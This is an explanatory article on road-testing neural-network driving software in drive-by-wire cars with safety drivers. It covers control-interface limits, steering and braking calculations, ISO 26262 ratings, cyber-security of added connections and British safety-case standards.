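# Testing learned driving software on public roads with drive-by-wire cars and safety drivers

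## The test car, the learned driver and the safety driver

Companies that develop self-driving cars test their software on public roads long before it can drive safely alone. The usual test vehicle is a production car with extra cameras and computers. The software controls the steering, brakes and motor electronically, while a trained safety driver sits in the driving seat, watches the road and takes over when the software makes a mistake. Some developers now use a neural network that learns from recordings of human driving to choose the car's path, whereas earlier systems followed rules written by engineers. According to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, the British company Wayve has run such cars in London since 2020, with the safety drivers that the law requires.

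Developers expect the network to fail, so two protections are in place for everyone else on the road. One is a control interface that limits what the software can do to the car and lets a human take over immediately. The other is the safety driver, whom some companies call a safety operator or test driver.

The base vehicle is the production car as its maker built it. It keeps its own brakes, steering and safety functions. Drive-by-wire means that electronic commands can operate the steering, brakes, drive and gear selection. Most test cars still have hydraulic brakes and a mechanical steering column that links the steering wheel to the road wheels. Wayve uses a Ford Mach-E that Driving Vision News (2026) described as close to series production, with a compact rack of graphics processors under the boot floor and room left for luggage.

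### From camera image to steering wheel

*EponaX* (2026), by a team at the Chinese company Horizon Robotics, describes a network that drove a test car around Shanghai. The network takes in images from one front camera and five surround cameras at three recent moments, and route information such as the next turn, the recommended lane and the speed limit. It outputs a path of 60 positions, each with a heading, covering the next six seconds. It produces a new path ten times a second, so a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres between paths. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) works at a similar pace, taking 99 milliseconds from input to plan.

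Other networks have different outputs. The comma.ai network in *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) outputs only a desired curvature and a desired acceleration. A car can't execute any of these outputs directly. The Wayve position paper *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (Hawke, E and colleagues, 2021) rejects wiring a network straight to the actuators, because classical control methods already follow a path very well.

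*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) describes one such controller in full, for a simulated car. The controller measures the average gap between successive points on the path and multiplies it by ten to get the desired speed. If the points are 0.8 metres apart, the desired speed is 8 metres per second, or about 29 km/h. The controller brakes when the car is going more than 10 per cent faster than the desired speed, or when the desired speed falls below 0.4 metres per second. To steer, it picks a point roughly four metres ahead and turns towards it. The size of each correction depends on the present error, the error accumulated over the last 40 steps and how fast the error is changing. Finally, the controller limits the results to fixed ranges. The throttle, for instance, never exceeds 75 per cent. A real car needs different numbers, but the order of operations is much the same.

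A controller like this has no information about whether a path is sensible, so it will follow a path into a parked van as accurately as a path around it. *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) points out that when successive paths are inconsistent, its steering and speed commands also become unstable.

The network and the controller make up the driving software, or autonomy stack, which decides how the car should move. The software sends its requests to the control interface, a layer of hardware and simple software. The interface checks each request, enforces the authority limits (caps on how far or how fast the software may steer, brake or accelerate) and passes the result to the base vehicle, whose own motors and brakes carry it out. The interface also detects an override, in which the safety driver regains control by steering,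 braking, accelerating or pressing a button.

### Why a learned driver is hard to test

Older driving software divides the job into stages. One module detects objects, another predicts where they will go, a third plans a manoeuvre, and engineers define what passes between them. A learned driver replaces most of this with a trained neural network. In the simplest form of training, developers show the network camera images recorded while a person drove, and adjust it until its output is close to what that person did at each moment.

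An engineer can find and read the code for red lights in hand-written software, but a learned driver has no list of rules to inspect. When it runs a red light, the network may have failed to detect the light, or it may have detected the light and linked it to the wrong lane. The two faults need different repairs, and in 2021 Hawke and colleagues listed telling them apart as an unsolved problem. *Alpamayo-R1* now generates a short written line of reasoning along with its plan. This helps an engineer review a drive afterwards, but even a plausible explanation doesn't provide a rule that someone could have checked beforehand.

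Retraining a network can change its behaviour in any situation, whereas engineers can change one rule in hand-written software and leave the rest alone. *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning* (Hawke, Shen and colleagues, 2019), which reports Wayve's first road tests, compared versions of one network. Adding information about motion raised the share of successful stops behind another car from 65 to 81 per cent, but the average distance between the safety driver's interventions on the rest of the driving fell from 306 to 253 metres. Each percentage is based on about 40 stops and each distance on about 20 interventions, so neither change is well established. Even so, kilometres driven with last month's version are only indirect evidence about this month's. The 2021 paper also left open how to revalidate a network quickly after each change.

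Open-loop evaluation, which tests each version on recorded drives before it goes on a road, is cheap and repeatable but can be badly misleading. Researchers feed the network old camera images and measure how far its path is from the one the human took. Goff and colleagues trained three versions of their network and tested them in a simulator, on steering only. The version with the smallest error on recorded data (0.361) passed 5 of 24 tests of settling into the lane, while the version with the largest error (0.394) passed all 24. *ChauffeurNet* (2018) had reported the same kind of reversal seven years earlier.

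The main reason is that a recording does not react to the network's steering. On the road, a small steering error puts the car slightly off line, so the next camera image differs a little from anything in the training data and the next error is likely to be larger. A recorded drive puts the car back on the human's line at every step, so *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that tests on recordings cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover from them. These tests also penalise good alternatives. If the human passed a cyclist on a wide arc and the network proposes to wait behind, the score counts the waiting as an error. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this fault among its reasons.

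Some recorded-data scores predict performance in a simulator better than plain distance error does. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for networks that had both a recorded-data score and a score for driving in a simulator. Distance error was nearly useless for predicting the simulator ranking, with a rank correlation of −0.36 across seven networks, where a perfect predictor would give −1. A newer score reached 0.90 across eight, which is a big improvement but on very few networks. This score drops to zero if the proposed path would cause a collision or leave the drivable area, and otherwise rewards progress, comfort and time to spare. The part that counts collisions reached only 0.45, partly because all eight networks already did almost equally well on it. All these correlations are with simulator scores, which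 also penalize driving too slowly, so a high correlation is little evidence of which networks would cause collisions on real streets.

Recorded data seem useful for ruling out hopeless versions. In Wayve's 2019 results, Hawke and colleagues tested nine versions on real roads. The four with errors below 0.08 on recorded data all averaged at least 177 metres between interventions, and the five with errors above 0.09 all averaged 154 metres or less. Among the best three, though, the one with the largest error went furthest. *DriveE2E* (2025) found a similar pattern in simulation, where error on recorded data correctly identified the worst-driving network but not the best.

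### Why developers test software they expect to fail

Simulation closes part of the gap, since the simulated car moves in response to the network, but it has its own limits. In a simulator that Goff and colleagues built by warping real images, a neighbouring car's driver does not react when the simulated car swerves towards them. Wayve's researchers found in 2019 that their basic network drove much better in their simulator than on the street. However, *ChauffeurNet* reproduced its simulated behaviour in a real car, and *Alpamayo-R1* reports that its gains in simulation carried over to urban roads. These results show that good behaviour can transfer, but they are much weaker evidence that a simulator will reveal the rare mistakes a network will make in traffic, which are the mistakes that matter here.

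So developers test on the road to find the software's mistakes, and they find many. The Shanghai car covered about 240 km and needed three to five safety-related interventions per 100 km, or about seven to twelve in total. An intervention is when a safety driver takes over because of what the software did or was about to do. Official reports often count disengagements, a broader category that includes any switch from software to human control, planned or not. Interventions also provide training data. Wayve's *Learned urban driving* (2019) lists both the moment of takeover and the human's correction among the signals a network can learn from.

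Testing learned driving software on public roads is acceptable only if the safety driver catches nearly all of its mistakes before they cause harm.

### The safety claim

In general form, the claim that makes this testing defensible has three parts:

1. The car always obeys the human over the software.
2. The software cannot create a danger faster than a human can correct it.
3. The human is watching and reacts correctly.

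comma.ai publishes almost the same conditions for openpilot, a driver-assistance system for ordinary owners, in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*. In openpilot a small separate circuit board connects the driving computer to the car. Pressing the brake pedal always makes the board stop accepting the software's commands, and the board also restricts what those commands can be. The company concludes that none of the system's functional safety depends on the neural network, and that users may alter the network freely as long as they leave the board and the driver monitoring alone.

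That conclusion, which would mean that an unproven network needs no safety argument of its own, holds for only one kind of mistake. An interface can block a violent swerve, but it cannot supply braking that the software never requested. A car that keeps rolling towards a pedestrian at a steady 30 km/h has exceeded no authority limit, so catching such dangerous omissions is entirely up to the human. comma.ai accepts this in its own document, which warns users never to rely on the car to take an action.

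They are also likely to be silent failures, which give the safety driver no warning. The driver has to notice that the car should have started braking and has not, decide that it is not going to, and act. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* puts the delay between a visible problem and the start of a response at a fraction of a second in the best case, and at tens of seconds in complex situations that require thought. At 50 km/h, a car covers 14 metres every second. What counts as "faster than a human can correct" depends on how alert the driver is and how quickly they understand the situation, so the engineers who set the authority limits are making an assumption about the driver.

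The miss rate is the share of dangerous software failures that the safety driver fails to correct in time. Knowing it would settle most of the argument. If the software produces four dangerous failures per 100 km and the safety driver misses one in a hundred, an uncorrected failure occurs every 2,500 km on average. With the same software and a safety driver who misses one in ten thousand, the average distance is 250,000 km.

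Some companies add a second person. The British developer Oxa says in *Safety is our business* that an operator monitors the system in real time during all testing, from inside or outside the vehicle. Developers may write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough in stated conditions.

### Automation levels and "minimal risk condition"

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). At Level 2, the software steers and controls speed while a human supervises. At Level 4, it drives without supervision inside its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. A prototype is classified by the level its developers intend for the finished product, so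 a test car can be called Level 4 before anybody has shown that its software can drive unsupervised. Its safety driver therefore does much the same supervising as a Level 2 driver.

The same standard, from SAE, defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a person or the automated system brings the car when a trip cannot or should not continue. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body, gives examples of the reasons: a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the driving system, or a human who does not respond to a request to take over. People may also loosely call a drive-by-wire test car with a safety driver a "minimal risk" platform, but they mean that they think it unlikely to hurt anyone.

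At Level 4 the software must be able to reach this state without human help. The car may stop on the hard shoulder, but SAE also counts a stop in its current path as minimal risk, even though that can be dangerous on a fast road. A supervised prototype may be unable to do either. When its software fails, the safety driver takes over and, if the car still works, usually keeps driving.

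## Engineering analysis: what the control interface can and cannot prevent

The control interface receives commands from the driving software and a few measurements from the car, such as its speed, steering angle and pedal positions. It can use these to block a command that would be dangerous almost anywhere, like full steering at high speed. It has no camera or map, so it cannot block a command that is dangerous only because of what is in front of the car.

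### Making a production car controllable

A computer can operate a car's controls through extra motors that turn the steering column and push the pedals. Many research cars worked this way, but *JKU-ITS Automobile for Research on Autonomous Vehicles* (Certad, Morales-Alvarez et al., 2023) describes such adaptations as complex, expensive and sometimes unreliable. The alternative is to use the systems a modern car already has. Electric power steering has a motor that helps turn the road wheels, adaptive cruise control can brake and accelerate, and automatic parking can turn the steering wheel. The developer then only has to send these systems the right commands.

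Many of those commands travel on the controller area network (CAN), the shared wiring on which a car's electronic modules broadcast short messages. Carmakers rarely publish what the messages mean. Costley, Kunz and colleagues (2017), in *Low Cost, Open-Source Testbed to Enable Full-Sized Automated Vehicle Research*, worked some of them out on an electric Ford Focus without help from the industry. They recorded everything one module sent while somebody pressed the accelerator, and when they played the recording back, the car accelerated. Then they split the recording in two, kept the part that still made the car accelerate, and repeated this until a single message remained.

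The brakes and steering were harder to control. The brake pedal's sensor connects directly to the module that runs the hydraulic brakes, so no network message could fully control the brakes. The steering motor responds to a sensor that measures how hard the driver twists the wheel. The team therefore imitated the sensors' signals. The accelerator pedal produces two voltages, one double the other, and the brake pedal produces two pulsed signals that move in opposite directions. Carmakers pair signals this way so the car can detect a broken sensor, and a good imitation has to reproduce both.

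Sending a false sensor signal to the power steering works on nearly any car, but it bypasses the tighter limit that a carmaker's lane-keeping function has on how hard it may turn the wheel. The power steering treats the signal as the driver's own effort and adds force to it, and the motor can be stronger than the driver's arms. In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma.ai recommends sending only the messages that the carmaker designed for driver assistance, because the car then applies its own limits as well. This is safer for a test vehicle where the car offers such messages, although the permitted steering force may be too small for sharp turns at junctions.

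Certad and colleagues took this approach with a Toyota RAV4 hybrid at Johannes Kepler University Linz. They wanted to keep all the car's original functions, let a human take over instantly at any moment, finish in under six months and spend less than €20,000. They chose comma.ai devices that plug into the car's diagnostic port, one of which also connects to the factory lane-keeping camera. They then wrote a program to link these devices to their research software.

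Companies also sell ready-made conversions. Dataspeed's *Autonomous Technology By-Wire Kit*, a brochure from a supplier near Detroit, lists cars including the Chrysler Pacifica and the Ford Mach-E. Several of the listed models must already have adaptive cruise control or parking assistance, which is consistent with the kit using factory motors. Dataspeed reports more than 500 installed kits. According to the reseller Level Five Supplies, the anti-lock brakes, stability control and airbags keep working, and the kit disconnects completely from the car's network when it is inactive. Both sources are sales documents, so they show what the kit is supposed to do but not how often it fails. They also differ on the emergency stop button, which the reseller describes as built in and the brochure lists as an optional accessory.

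### What the interface checks

Dataspeed's *Universal Lat/Lon Controller User’s Guide* describes a program inside the kit that runs every 20 milliseconds. The driving software sends it a desired speed or acceleration and a desired curvature or rate of turn. The program converts these into pedal and steering commands if several conditions hold.

One check in the control interface requires the latest command to have arrived within the past 100 milliseconds. If the driving computer crashes while the car is moving at 30 mph, the interface stops sending commands after about 1.3 metres. The check doesn't catch a new message that contains an old plan, which can happen when a camera freezes. A related kind of stale command preceded the crash of a TuSimple truck in 2022. To catch old plans, a developer has to attach the time of the original sensor data to each plan and make the interface reject plans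 that are too old.

The program also limits steering. It takes the highest permitted lateral acceleration, which is the sideways acceleration that passengers feel in a bend, and calculates the largest steering wheel angle that respects it:

maximum angle = γ × arctan(L × a / v²)

Here γ is the steering ratio, L the wheelbase, a the lateral acceleration limit and v the speed. For a car with a 3-metre wheelbase, a steering ratio of 16 and Dataspeed's default limit of 4 m/s², the software may turn the steering wheel about 61 degrees at 30 mph but only 15 degrees at 60 mph. At 10 mph it may turn the wheel nearly 500 degrees, close to full lock, so the limit barely restricts steering at parking speeds. A separate limit controls how fast the steering wheel may turn.

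AutonomouStuff's PACMod, another conversion kit, takes commands that are closer to the hardware. According to AutonomouStuff's documentation, the software requests a pedal position between 0 and 1, and a steering wheel angle and rotation speed. The same pedal position can produce different braking in a full car and an empty one, so a developer who wants a limit in m/s² has to add the conversion between pedal position and deceleration. PACMod reports whether each system is enabled, faulty or overridden, and marks many of its measurements as valid or invalid.

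Authority limits protect people only if the driving software can't change them. In Dataspeed's controller, the limits come from a configuration message that the developer's computer sends several times a second, and that message can set the lateral limit anywhere from 1 to 12.75 m/s². The top of that range is about 1.3 times the acceleration of gravity, which is more than ordinary road tyres can produce, so a limit set there has no practical effect. Another program can also send steering or pedal commands straight to the actuators, in which case the controller stops sending its own and resumes 70 milliseconds after the other commands stop. This flexibility is useful to engineers, who buy the kit for many purposes, but a developer who wants to rely on the limits in a safety argument has to fix them somewhere the computer running the learned driver can't change them.

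### Giving control back

In a car with Dataspeed's drive-by-wire controller, the safety driver can override the software by pressing a pedal, moving the gear selector or turning the steering wheel. Overriding one control stops the controller from operating any of them until something clears the override. The driving software can do this itself by setting a single bit in its command message. If a developer sets that bit permanently for convenience, the software could resume soon after the driver lets go. openpilot is stricter, because once the driver has pressed the brake, its interface board passes on no more commands until a person switches cruise control back on.

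The interface also has to distinguish an override from an accidental touch. If the force threshold is too low, a driver resting a hand on the wheel may switch the software off without noticing, and if it is too high, the driver loses time overcoming the steering motor. UN Regulation 79, the international rule on steering equipment, limits the force needed to override a lane-keeping system to 50 newtons (UNECE, 2019). This is about the weight of five litres of water, which a person can manage with one hand. The regulation covers the approval of production cars and does not necessarily bind a converted prototype, but there is little reason to accept a heavier override in a car whose software is less mature.

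After an override or a fault, these interfaces normally stop sending commands and leave the human to drive. comma.ai defends this by arguing that doing nothing is always a safe option at Level 2. That is reasonable on a straight road with an attentive driver, but not in a bend. At 30 mph, a bend of 90-metre radius requires a lateral acceleration of 2 m/s². If the steering suddenly returned to the centre, the car would be a metre off its line after one second, which is as bad as many steering mistakes.

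UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires a failing driver-assistance system to reduce its assistance gradually if that is safe, and to keep the car controllable for the driver when it switches off. A test car needs a similar fallback, such as briefly holding the last safe steering angle while an alarm sounds, with the safety driver still able to override it.

### Rating a steering fault under ISO 26262

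ISO 26262 is the international standard for keeping people safe when electrical or electronic parts in road vehicles malfunction, which it calls functional safety. Engineers rate each malfunction in a given driving situation on three scales. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure runs from E0 to E4, with E4 for situations that make up more than about a tenth of driving time. Controllability runs from C0 to C3. C1 means that at least 99 per cent of drivers could avoid harm, C2 at least 90 per cent, and C3 fewer than that. Together the ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous engineering. If the risk is low, the malfunction gets no ASIL.

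Suppose the software suddenly requests full steering at 30 mph on a two-way street. The car could hit an oncoming vehicle or a pedestrian, so severity is S3. Many test cars mostly drive in cities at this speed, so exposure is E4. If the tyres can produce 8 m/s² of lateral acceleration, the car moves 0.8 metres sideways in under half a second, before most drivers could respond, so controllability is C3. This is the only combination that gives ASIL D.

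An authority limit leaves the severity and exposure ratings alone and improves the controllability rating:

| Sudden wrong steering at 30 mph | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No authority limit | S3 | E4 | C3 | ASIL D |
| Limit that at least 90% of drivers can handle | S3 | E4 | C2 | ASIL C |
| Limit that at least 99% of drivers can handle | S3 | E4 | C1 | ASIL B |

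The ASIL D requirement now applies to the interface, which must prevent full steering whatever the network outputs. This is better than applying it to the network, because nobody knows how to develop a large neural network to ASIL D. An interface has a handful of inputs and fixed rules, and engineers can test every rule on both sides of its threshold. It also stays the same when the developer retrains the network, so most of the evidence about it remains valid.

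However, the lower rating depends on the driver staying attentive. The Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, carried out this kind of analysis on automated lane centering for the road safety regulator NHTSA. It identified five vehicle-level hazards, which it rated from ASIL B to ASIL D for Level 2 systems that keep the driver engaged. For Level 2 systems whose drivers might stop paying attention, it rated all five ASIL D. A test developer who claims the lower rating therefore needs evidence that its safety drivers stay attentive, which the interface can't provide.

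A more basic difficulty is that the controllability classes suit malfunctions that hardly ever happen. ISO 26262's hardware target for ASIL D is less than one dangerous random failure in 100 million hours. If a learned driver requests a dangerous swerve once an hour, and safety drivers handle 99 per cent of them, one goes uncorrected every 100 hours. The test programme would be unacceptable even though the swerves would get a respectable C1 rating.

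A network that misjudges a junction has also not malfunctioned in the standard's sense, because every component may be working as built. Graubohm and Maurer (2024), in *Besondere Anforderungen des automatisierten Fahrens an den Entwurf*, point to a separate standard, ISO 21448, for unsafe behaviour caused by a function's performance limits. They add that developers must evaluate the remaining risk and may accept it only up to a point. So the ASIL calculation justifies building the interface carefully, but it does not estimate how safe the testing is.

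### How far a wrong steer moves the car

Whether a driver can handle a limited swerve depends on how much room the car has. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. Many city lanes are narrower, and a 3-metre lane leaves 0.55 metres on each side.

A control interface might limit lateral acceleration to 3 m/s² and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, to 5 m/s³. If the software makes the worst request these limits allow, lateral acceleration rises for 0.6 seconds and then stays at 3 m/s². During the rise, the car moves 5 × 0.6³ / 6 = 0.18 metres sideways and reaches a sideways speed of 0.9 m/s. Over the next 0.4 seconds it moves another 0.9 × 0.4 + ½ × 3 × 0.4² = 0.60 metres. After one second the car has moved 0.78 metres, and its side has just about reached the lane marking. After 1.5 seconds it has moved 2.2 metres, and much of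 the car is in the next lane.

Regulation 79 has the same two numbers, 3 m/s² and 5 m/s³, for lane-keeping systems in cars, and Regulation 171 repeats them. But both regulations apply the jerk limit to an average over half a second, which is more permissive than it looks. A system could jump straight to 2.5 m/s², wait half a second, go up to 3 m/s² and still comply. No real steering system can jump instantly, so the true worst case is somewhere between the first two rows below:

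| Steering limits, at 30 mph | Sideways movement after 1.0 s | After 1.5 s | Time to move 0.8 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s², jerk never above 5 m/s³ | 0.8 m | 2.2 m | 1.0 s |
| 3 m/s², jerk averaged over half a second | 1.3 m | 3.1 m | 0.8 s |
| Dataspeed's default limits | 1.5 m | 3.7 m | 0.8 s |

comma.ai's own figure agrees with the second row. In its documentation page *Safety*, the company follows the industry standards ISO 11270 and ISO 15622 and calculates that 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation moves the car one metre sideways. A jump to 2.5 m/s² gives almost exactly that result, whereas the smoother build-up would take 1.1 seconds.

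The defaults in the Dataspeed row come in different units. Besides the 4 m/s² limit, the controller limits the car's angular acceleration to 1 rad/s². Multiplying that by the speed, 13.4 m/s, gives a lateral jerk of 13.4 m/s³, nearly three times the figure in the regulations. With these defaults, the car could swerve almost twice as far in the first second as the basic calculation suggests.

Even these figures make the driver's task look easier than it is, because the car keeps moving sideways after the driver starts to respond. In the first row, it is moving sideways at 2.1 m/s after one second. If the driver then steers back hard enough to produce 4 m/s² the other way, the car drifts another half a metre before it begins to return. To keep the whole movement within 0.8 metres, the driver has to be steering back after about 0.8 seconds in the first row and about 0.6 seconds in the second.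 Human response takes a fraction of a second at best, so only a driver who is watching the road with hands on or very near the wheel has time to correct the car, and a driver with folded arms probably does not.

Halving both limits would halve every distance, to 0.4 metres after one second and 1.1 metres after 1.5 seconds, but it would also restrict what the software can do. Around a junction corner with a 10-metre radius, a limit of 3 m/s² allows about 12 mph and a limit of 1.5 m/s² about 9 mph, which is slow but workable. The tighter limit would also prevent the software from swerving sharply around a child who runs into the road. That is acceptable for a prototype, because there is no good reason yet to trust the network with emergency swerves and the safety driver can still make one.

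These limits largely fail to prevent two kinds of wrong action. First, a network may steer gently towards the wrong side of the road at 0.3 m/s², far below any sensible limit, and use up the spare 0.8 metres in 2.3 seconds. The driver has more time to react, but the movement is easier to mistake for normal driving. Second, the car may pull away when it should stay still. With Dataspeed's acceleration limit at its maximum of 3 m/s² and a jerk limit of 3 m/s³, a stationary car moves half a metre in the first second and 1.6 metres in 1.5 seconds. That may be too far if someone is crossing directly in front of the bumper. Safety drivers can reduce this risk by keeping a foot on or just above the brake while the car waits at a crossing.

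### When the car should brake and does not

Authority limits can't make the car brake when the software hasn't requested braking. If a car approaches a stationary queue at 30 mph without slowing, the safety driver cannot tell at once that anything is wrong. A human driver braking comfortably at 3 m/s² would start 30 metres before the queue. If the car reaches that point without braking, it may still be about to brake. If the safety driver waits half a second to see, the car travels 6.7 metres. It travels another 13.4 metres in the one second the driver then needs to get the brakes working, leaving 9.9 metres. Braking at 8 m/s², close to a road car's best on dry tarmac, takes 11.2 metres from this speed, so the car hits the queue at about 10 mph. Without the half-second wait, it would have stopped with more than 5 metres to spare. With a full second of waiting, it hits the queue at about 25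 mph.

The one-second response is an assumption for this example, but the asymmetry does not depend on it. A driver can feel a sudden swerve as it happens, but has to notice that the car hasn't braked when it should have. A driver who has watched the software brake late but successfully many times also has a reason to wait. A developer can shorten the wait by telling safety drivers to brake at a fixed point, whether or not they think the software would have coped. This causes some unnecessary interventions and loses some data about what the network would have done. Displaying the planned path and speed can also help, as long as the display doesn't draw the driver's eyes away from the road at the wrong moment.

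Limits on braking can make the problem worse. Developers set them because an unnecessary sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision. When the software sends a lower target speed, Dataspeed's controller slows the car by default at up to 1.5 m/s². At that rate, stopping from 30 mph takes 60 metres. At the highest setting, 6 m/s², it takes 15 metres. A low limit reduces the danger from a false alarm but also weakens a correct emergency stop, and an interface without cameras can't distinguish the two. Regulation 171 permits harder braking when safety requires it, which is sensible for a complete system but gives the designer of a simple interface no rule to implement.

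The base vehicle's automatic emergency braking offers some protection. It uses the carmaker's sensors and software, so it may detect an obstacle the learned driver has missed. Under Regulation 171, a driver-assistance system must not switch it off or suppress it. Test developers have sometimes disabled it, as Uber did with its Volvos, because two systems that can both brake may interfere with each other. For example, the car might brake hard while the learned driver is steering round an obstacle, and the learned driver would then have to continue from a situation it had not planned.

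A less obvious conflict is between the accelerator and emergency braking. Pressing the accelerator firmly overrides many emergency braking systems, on the assumption that the driver has a reason. In a car that imitates the pedal sensor, a request from the driving software produces the same signal as a driver's foot, so it might cancel the emergency braking just when a serious software error has made it necessary. Developers need to test this on a closed track for each base vehicle and conversion method, because checking that the emergency braking light is on is not enough.

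Even when it works, emergency braking is a last resort. Regulation 171 defines an imminent collision as one that braking at less than 5 m/s² can't avoid. At 30 mph, stopping at 5 m/s² takes 18 metres, so a system that waits until a collision is imminent brakes well after a careful human would have started to slow down.

A developer can also add an independent braking system. Dataspeed's controller allows this because it gives up control of the pedals as soon as separate brake commands arrive. But a system that decides when to brake has to detect pedestrians and vehicles, so it is no longer small or easy to check. It leaves fewer omissions for the safety driver to catch, but it can also make mistakes.

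### Faults, confusion and intruders

If the test relies on the interface for safety, the interface must not fail. A fault could make it command full steering on its own, or keep passing commands to the motors after the driver has braked. Graubohm and Maurer distinguish random hardware failures, such as a component burning out, from systematic faults introduced in design or production. A second processor can detect many random failures, but it helps much less with a design mistake if both processors run the same code.

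Developers reduce systematic faults through careful coding, testing and failure analysis. comma.ai applies strict coding rules to the safety-related parts of openpilot and tests each release in simulation, on hardware and in cars. Anyone who changes the safety code in their own version may not use the openpilot trademark, and must still keep and pass the full set of safety tests. According to Level Five Supplies, Dataspeed's engineers list how each module and the whole vehicle could fail, then look for remedies. Developers also need to read the documentation carefully. For example, Dataspeed's guide gives the default jerk limit for braking as 5 m/s³ in one place and 10 m/s³ in another, so a developer ought to measure it.

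Faults in the base vehicle also matter. In NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment Automated Lane Centering ALC System Appendices*, Volpe's researchers found no recalls that they could attribute directly to lane-keeping or lane-centering systems, but noted that recalls for faulty steering or brakes could affect these functions. Few lane-centering systems were on sale at the time, so the absence of recalls is weak evidence. Test fleet operators have to keep up with the carmaker's recalls and check that an update to the car has not changed how it responds to the interface.

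Mode confusion occurs when the driver is wrong about who or what is in control. Dataspeed's controller can operate the steering while leaving the pedals alone, or the reverse, so a driver who sees the wheel turning may assume that the software is also managing the speed. The car's factory cruise control or lane keeping can add to the confusion. Regulation 171 requires designs that avoid such confusion, and forbids a car from switching automatically to another continuous driving function when the driver turns the assistance off. A test car should likewise have one unmistakable signal that the software is driving and a distinct sound when the software stops driving.

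Interface updates can also confuse drivers. An earlier version of comma.ai's rules, *openpilot Safety*, let the driver regain control by pressing either pedal. The current version names only the brake pedal and the cancel button. A driver used to the old behaviour could press the accelerator and expect full control while the software is still steering. Companies need to retrain their drivers whenever they change the interface, even slightly.

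The added data connection is also a security weakness. Costley and colleagues showed that a device plugged into the diagnostic port of their Ford could control its acceleration, and a small student team worked out how to automate the car in just under a year. Earlier researchers they cite had made a car ignore its brake pedal. Authority limits fixed in separate hardware still constrain an intruder who gets into the driving computer, but not one who reaches the car's network behind the interface. Wireless links give intruders more opportunity, and in the Linz RAV4 one of the two comma.ai devices communicates with the main computer over Wi-Fi. A switch that physically disconnects the interface would help against both faults and intruders, as long as the safety driver can reach it without looking.

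### Cars with no steering column

In most test cars, the mechanical steering column and hydraulic brakes let the driver steer and brake without electronics as a last resort, though this takes heavy effort without power assistance. Steer-by-wire removes the steering backup, because a sensor reads the steering wheel and a motor turns the road wheels, with no shaft connecting them. A few production cars already work this way.

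Regulation 79 permits steer-by-wire and compensates with stricter rules on failures. If part of the system that carries the steering signal fails, the driver must still be able to steer as well as before, which in practice requires duplicate sensors, wiring and processors. If that system loses its energy source, enough stored energy must remain for 24 figure-of-eight manoeuvres at 10 km/h, in loops 40 metres across, which is about 6 kilometres, or 36 minutes, of driving. A car with a serious steering fault must not be able to continue indefinitely above 10 km/h. If steering and brakes share an energy source and it fails, steering has priority.

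GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulation, lists proposals from May 2026 to amend UN Regulation 79. One would add requirements on software identification and software updates to Regulation 79 and a dozen other UN regulations. Test fleets normally update their software often, so knowing exactly which software is in the steering system matters even more for them than for a family car.

For supervised testing, the main change is how an override works. With a steering column, a driver who pulls hard enough can move the road wheels against the motor, and the 50-newton rule refers to that force. Without a column, the driver's pull is only an electronic signal, and software determines whether it takes priority over the learned driver's command. Becker, describing work for NHTSA on power steering and steer-by-wire, notes that the safety of advanced driving systems depends partly on these steering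 systems. A well-designed steer-by-wire system may fail less often than a conventional system that has been poorly converted. But the developer has to show that no fault in the driving software or the control interface can reach the electronics that read the driver's steering wheel, and this is much easier to show in a car with a column.

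## Safety cases, codes of practice and licences

An authority limit keeps a steering error manageable only if the safety driver is watching the road and responds within about a second. Companies use a safety case to explain how they will ensure this, and they take much of its structure from published standards and government codes, most of which are voluntary. In Britain a company can test learned driving software on public roads without a permit, but Wayve and Uber needed licences under minicab law for their London passenger service.

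### What the standards cover

SAE's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020), usually called J3018, covers testing Level 3 to Level 5 prototypes with a test driver in the car. It doesn't cover Level 2 systems. A prototype's level depends on what its developers are aiming for, so if two companies tested equally immature networks on the same street, J3018 might apply to only one of them.

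It recommends that novice test drivers work with experienced ones until they have learned the right reactions. It also says managers should explain any update that changes how the car drives, and engineers shouldn't retune the software during a drive until somebody qualified has judged the risk. Developers who add parts to a production car should analyse and test every connection between the old hardware and the new.

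J3018 also assumes that the developer has followed a conventional engineering process, such as the V-model, in which engineers write requirements and later test the product against each one. *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (Loba, Graubohm and Maurer, 2024) describes a strictly sequential V-model as unsuitable for complex new systems, because nobody knows all the requirements at the start. Such a process is especially unsuitable for a learned driver, whose developers replace many written requirements with examples of human driving.

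J3018 accepts "shadow mode" testing as an alternative to built-in self-checks. In shadow mode, the new software calculates what it would do but does not control the car. This is safe, but the network's mistakes never accumulate, which is also a weakness of tests on recorded drives.

The main British document on safety cases is PAS 1881, BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials*. A PAS is a specification that BSI produces quickly to meet an urgent need, and it doesn't have the status of a full British Standard. The current edition, published on 16 March 2026, applies to tests with a safety driver or operator inside the vehicle who can intervene immediately.

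Developers who follow PAS 1881 have to show that the test poses no unreasonable risk and that they have made the risks "as low as reasonably practicable". An earlier edition, BSI's *Assuring the safety of automated vehicle trials and testing* (2020), defines this as having taken every measure that doesn't require a grossly disproportionate amount of money, time and effort. The principle requires a company to justify leaving out a protection that takes little money, time or effort, but it doesn't set a maximum rate of injuries, so two careful companies could both satisfy it with very different miss rates.

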